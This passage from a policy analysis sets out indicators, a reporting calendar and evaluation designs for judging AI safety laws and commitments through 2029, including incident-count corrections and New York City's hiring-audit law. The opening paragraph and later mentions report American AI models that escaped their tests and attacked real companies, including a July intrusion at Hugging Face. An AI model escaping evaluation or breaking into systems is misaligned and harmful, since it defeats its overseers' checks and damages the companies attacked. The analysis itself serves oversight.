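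The value of export controls depends on which harm someone fears most. If it is a Chinese military advantage, delaying China's AI development helps even if American developers are reckless, though it is uncertain whether restricting chips limits the weapons that matter. Someone who mainly fears that a developer will lose control of a model has more urgent reason to worry about whichever country develops advanced AI first, and the models that escaped their tests and attacked real companies this summer were American.

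## Which indicators could give an answer by 2029

Nobody will know by the end of 2029 whether these seven measures have made a catastrophe less likely. But the most doubtful step in each measure's causal theory is mostly about what a few companies and officials do, and their actions leave records. For each measure, the table gives one indicator and the results to expect if the theory is right and if it is wrong.

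| Measure | Step most in doubt | Indicator | If the theory is right | If it is wrong | Who holds the data, and when they are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Breaking a promise costs the company something | Contracts, funding or staff lost because of a breach | Some customers, investors or employees leave and give the breach as their reason | Breaches continue at no visible cost | Customers, investors and staff; no date |
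| Anthropic's policy | The company holds back a model when that is expensive | Releases delayed or limited after a bad finding | At least one costly delay that the policy explains | Bad findings lead to revised rules and releases on schedule | Anthropic; Risk Reports every three to six months |
| EU rules | The AI Office notices weak tests and makes the developer reconsider | Tests, safeguards or release dates that change after a request | Changes that the developer had not planned | Requests and replies, but no changes | AI Office and developers; the reviews due in August 2028 and August 2029 need not cover it |
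| SB 53 | Officials learn from reports and act on them | Incidents the state first heard of through a report; amendments based on them | Some of both | Empty summaries, or ones that repeat the news | Cal OES; yearly from January 2027 |
| Audits | Auditors report faults that their clients would rather hide | Share of known or planted faults that auditors find | Auditors find most of them | Clean reports on companies where others find violations | Developers and auditors in Illinois; audits from January 2028 |
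| Government testing | Testers find flaws that the developer would have missed | Share of reported flaws that were new to the developer and fixed before release | A large share | Mostly duplicates, or fixes after release | AISI, CAISI and developers; no date |
| Chip export controls | A shortage of chips is what keeps Chinese models behind | Capability gap in months, set against chips delivered | The gap holds, and narrows after large H200 deliveries | The gap closes whether or not chips arrive | Epoch AI and CAISI publish gaps, BIS has the licences; no date |

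The table leaves out the last step in the argument for export controls, which is that slowing Chinese AI reduces harm. This step is the weakest, and no public indicator provides evidence for or against it.

Only three rows have a date by which someone has promised, or is legally required, to publish something useful: Anthropic's Risk Reports, California's summaries and the Illinois audits. The EU reviews have firm dates, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to report whether any developer changed its plans. The other three rows depend on people volunteering what they know. Policy scorecards are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores each provision of the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, but states that the scores cover what a policy provides on paper, not how well it works.

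### The calendar to 2029

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | California: yearly summaries of incidents and of whistleblowers' reports, and yearly advice on whom the law should cover |
| From 1 January 2028 | New York: yearly report on incidents. Illinois: framework duty and yearly audits begin |
| By 2 August 2028 | EU: first four-yearly report, including the AI Office's powers and resources |
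| From 1 January 2029 | Illinois: yearly public report on incidents |
| By 2 August 2029 | EU: evaluation of the whole AI Act |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the New York date, which matches the legal text on the New York State Senate website. The Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state laws set the day a yearly duty begins, so a first report could appear months later. Illinois developers also have 30 days to publish an audit after receiving it. If a developer hires its first auditor late in 2028, the public will not see the result until 2029.

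By the end of 2029 there should be three incident summaries from California, two from New York and one from Illinois. Adding their counts together would be a mistake, because the three laws cover the same large developers and one incident could appear in every state's count. Readers couldn't spot the duplicates because the summaries are anonymous. The New York and Illinois laws also don't add many kinds of incident to those California covers. Illinois copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could be missing from all the summaries.

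### Why the number of reports misleads

Suppose 80 precursor events happen in 2027, and companies detect and report a quarter of them. In 2028 better safeguards cut the true number to 40, while better monitoring lets companies catch half. Officials receive the same number of reports in both years:

80 × 0.25 = 20

40 × 0.50 = 20

The danger has halved, but the number of reports is still 20. If the safeguards had achieved nothing, reports would have doubled to 40, and AI would have appeared to be becoming more dangerous. This error often makes good measures look less effective than they are, because the same law may push companies both to prevent incidents and to look harder for them.

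Evaluators can estimate the detection rate, instead of assuming that it stays constant, by comparing companies' reports with events that victims, security firms or journalists found independently. Suppose companies report 20 events in 2027 and outsiders find 16, of which 4 are also in the companies' reports. Companies therefore reported a quarter of the events that outsiders found, which suggests a true total of about 80. If companies again report 20 events in 2028, including 6 of the 12 that outsiders find, the estimated total is about 40. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

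The estimates are rough when the numbers are this small. The 2027 overlap could easily have been 2 or 6 by chance instead of 4, and the estimated total would then have been 160 or 53. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, which they may not be. For example, Hugging Face noticed July's intrusion before OpenAI announced it. If companies mostly report what outsiders have found or are about to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

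Under California's SB 53, both developers and members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and reports are supposed to include the date and a short description. Cal OES can therefore match individual incidents across the two sets of reports, which readers of the state's summaries can't do. It must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. If it reviewed both, it could publish each year the number of incidents that appear in both sets, without identifying any company.

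A developer could also measure its own detection rate by staging incidents without warning the staff who watch for them. If staff catch 10 of 40 staged incidents, the true rate is probably between 14% and 40%, so 20 reported incidents would imply roughly 50 to 140 real ones. This range is wide, and staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, but the estimate is better than assuming that only 20 incidents occurred.

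Incident counts need a separate correction for growth in the use of AI. If companies run four times as many agents and the number of incidents doubles, each agent has become half as likely to cause one, although the public faces twice as many. The rate per agent is better for judging whether safeguards are improving, and the total for estimating how much harm to expect.

### New York City's hiring law

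An evaluator can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing which firms the rule covers. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, nobody outside the firms can know which ones it covers.

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that heavily influences hiring or promotion decisions. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law was expected to make applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to choose fairer ones.

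For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in the autumn of 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

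Only 18 of the 391 employers published an audit, but this may not mean that most of the others broke the law. The law applies only if the tool weighs heavily enough in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. If half of the 391 used covered tools, about 9% of those published an audit. If only 20 did, 90% of them published one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or never had to follow it. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, a change that a count of audit reports would miss.

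The published audits were also suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, since a bad ratio could help someone win a discrimination case, while the city's fines stop at $1,500 per violation per day and depend on somebody noticing the violation.

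The city's enforcement did not supply the missing facts. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints under the law when they published, but the misrouted calls suggest that the lack of complaints was poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

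The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. It blames part of the failure on the theory of change, since employers had to disclose bias but did not have to stop using the biased tool. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. If it uses these resources to investigate hiring tools, it will probably record more violations even if employers are behaving better.

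Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves, and both states will publish the names of those that file. Evaluators will have a list to count against, although it will omit any developer that wrongly thinks it is exempt. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in the state's law, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

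For incidents, however, null compliance remains a problem. If Cal OES's first summary lists no incidents, there may have been nothing serious to report, companies may have failed to notice incidents, or they may have noticed them and decided they did not meet the definition. The state could check for the last possibility by asking each developer for a yearly list of events it considered reporting but did not.

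### Designs for about ten companies

Most standard evaluation designs need more firms than frontier AI has, but some can be adapted.

When a rule starts on different dates in different places, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't yet. This method is less useful for the state AI laws, even though California's began in January 2026, New York's begins in January 2027 and the Illinois framework duty begins in January 2028. The same companies sell the same models in all three states, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's law, SB 53, inspired the other two. A developer that already publishes a framework for California will have little to change when Illinois requires one.

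The laws' dates are useful for evaluation only where their requirements differ. Only Illinois will require audits, starting in January 2028, so an evaluator could compare the same companies' frameworks before and after that date to see whether false claims become rarer. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, so if reports start reaching California sooner in 2027, New York's deadline is a likely reason. Other changes at the same time could distort both comparisons.

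Researchers can also compare firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But few AI developers have revenue near a $500 million threshold. Even if there were five on each side, and four of the covered firms and two of the others added a safeguard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Developers can also choose to stay below a threshold. Several models trained with just under 10^26 operations would undermine the comparison, though they would be good evidence that the law had changed behaviour.

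Randomisation becomes feasible if the unit is a claim instead of a company. Ten frameworks with 40 checkable claims each would provide 400 claims. A regulator could announce that it would inspect a random half of them in depth and give the rest an ordinary reading. A year later, a separate team would check all 400. With 200 claims in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of false claims from 20% to 10%. The experiment in Gujarat randomised plants in a similar way. The main weakness is that both groups of claims belong to the same companies. Staff might take more care over everything, which would hide part of the effect, or neglect the claims not selected for deep inspection, which would exaggerate it.

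Forecasts can stand in for a missing comparison group if forecasters record them before the measure starts. In 2027, a panel could estimate how many of ten developers would have published an independent safety audit by the end of 2029 if Illinois had never required one. If the panel estimated three and the real number was nine, an evaluator could provisionally attribute the other six to the law. Nobody can check the panel's estimate, because it concerns what would have happened without the law. An evaluator can at least ask the same people to forecast outcomes the law doesn't affect, and give less weight to those whose forecasts are poor.

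Early forecasts also stop a measure's sponsors from describing their expectations after the results are in, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy.

### One framework duty, worked through

A duty to publish a safety framework is hardest to evaluate for companies that published one voluntarily. The best test case is a developer that has just become subject to the duty. Suppose a company has $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. In January 2028 it becomes a large developer under SB 53 and publishes its first framework. In May it delays a new model by six weeks to finish testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator wants to know whether the duty caused the delay.

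Following the outline of contribution analysis, the evaluator first confirms that the published framework contains this test. The main task is then to examine rival explanations. An early result might have alarmed the staff, a large customer might have asked for the test, or the model might have been late for ordinary engineering reasons.

Process tracing then means estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be if the duty caused the delay, and how likely if it did not. Some evidence is necessary for the duty to be the cause. If the people who made the decision had never seen the framework, the duty can hardly have influenced them, but the fact that they had seen it proves little. Evaluators call this a hoop test. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that is close to decisive, such as a message from April saying that the release must wait because the framework promises this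 test. The absence of such a message would mean much less, since people often decide such things in conversation.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the duty caused the delay ÷ chance if it did not)

The table assumes that the evaluator begins with a 30% belief that the duty caused the delay. The other probabilities are also invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the duty caused the delay | Chance if it did not | Belief if the evidence is there | Belief if it is missing |
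|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers had read the framework | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| A message gives the framework as the reason | 30% | 2% | 92% | 37% |

The last row starts from 45% because an evaluator would look for the message only after the duty had passed the hoop test. A belief of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. Passing the hoop test multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, which gives odds of 0.81, or a belief of 45%. Finding the message multiplies the odds by another 15 and raises the belief to 92%.

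Reasonable people would choose different probabilities, and an evaluator who chose them after reading the messages could reach almost any conclusion. The evaluator should therefore write down the probabilities beforehand, along with which decisions to study, for example every release in 2028 by a newly covered developer, including those that went ahead on time. If the duty explains one delay among twelve releases, it made a difference, but a much smaller one than the delay alone would suggest.

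The practical obstacle is access, because an outside researcher can read a company's published framework but not its internal messages. An Illinois auditor might see some of them, but the audit is about compliance and doesn't have to cover why the company acted. The attorney general could demand them in an investigation, but a company under investigation has a strong incentive to say that it took its framework seriously. A confidential study by someone with no power to punish the company would probably get more honest answers.

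An evaluator who was 92% confident that the duty caused the delay would still have to find out what the six weeks achieved. The hazard fell if the test found a dangerous ability and the company added a safeguard. If the test found nothing, the company learned something about its model but did not make it safer.

### When firms know what evaluators count

The message in that example would be weaker evidence once companies knew that evaluators were looking for it. Lawyers would advise managers to mention the framework in every release decision. If such a message appeared in 15% rather than 2% of cases where the duty had made no difference, finding one would raise the belief from 45% to only 62%.

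The social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in the 1970s. An indicator usually works because careful firms do something that careless firms don't bother with. When a regulator or grader rewards it, the careless firms start doing it too.

An indicator can become less informative once developers are rewarded for improving it. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, five are careful and five are careless. Before anyone tracks risk ratings, four of the careful developers and one of the careless ones publish a rating for every model. A published rating is then a useful sign, because 80% of the developers that publish one are careful. After an index starts awarding points for ratings, all five careful developers and four of the careless ones publish them. The number of developers publishing ratings has risen from five to nine, but only 56% of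 them are careful, and no model has become safer.

Firms may also adjust the measurement itself, particularly near a cut-off. Most of the hiring audits in New York City reported ratios above 0.8, the safe side of the cut-off, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors reported readings on the safe side of the legal limit. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether employers had hidden bad audits, measured badly or used fair tools. The same problem arises with any indicator that firms have a reason to manage.

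Penalties make incident counts especially unreliable. A company that expects a fine for each report has a reason to monitor less, because it can't report incidents it doesn't detect. A regulator can reduce this incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by keeping the reports it uses for learning separate from those it uses for enforcement.

Evaluators can also make an indicator harder for companies to game by randomly choosing which facts to check after the company has published its framework, or by collecting the data from someone else, such as the customers whose systems a model broke into. Keeping an indicator secret until the measurement is over works once or twice, but companies can't improve on something they don't know about, and a government will struggle to defend secret criteria. Evaluators should expect to replace behaviour indicators every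 few years, and should keep measuring the old ones for a while to see how far the old and new results have diverged.

### Review dates and expiry

Legislators can make an evaluation more likely by writing it into the rule. New York's yearly report must include any recommended updates to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's summary. The Illinois report must do the same from 2029. For its yearly advice, California's Department of Technology is only required to consider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition that mattered in July, that of a critical safety incident, isn't on the list.

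These clauses require regular reviews of the law. But in New York and Illinois the reviewer is the office that runs the reporting system, and the clauses don't specify what result would count against the law. An agency can comply every year by listing the incidents it received and recommending small improvements.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends unless they vote to keep it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date suits a field in which a rule can go out of date before it takes effect, and it gives the officials running the programme a reason to gather evidence that it works.

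A useful rule could lapse because nobody can prove its value. Legislators would learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked from seven years without a catastrophe. Companies may also delay expensive safeguards if they expect the rule to expire, which would make it look weak when legislators vote on renewal. That vote may depend much more on lobbying than on any report.

Expiry dates therefore suit some duties better than others. A duty to publish a framework could end after four years unless an evaluator with access to internal records finds that the framework changed at least a set share of release decisions in a random sample. Incident reporting should not expire on the same terms, because it supplies evidence for judging the other duties. If the reports are empty, legislators should first check whether the definition of an incident is too narrow.

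Such a clause also needs a baseline, which nobody can collect after the measure takes effect. For the Illinois audits, the baseline year is 2027. During that year, an evaluator would have to record how often developers skip promised tests or publish claims inconsistent with their own logs, before the audits can affect their behavior.
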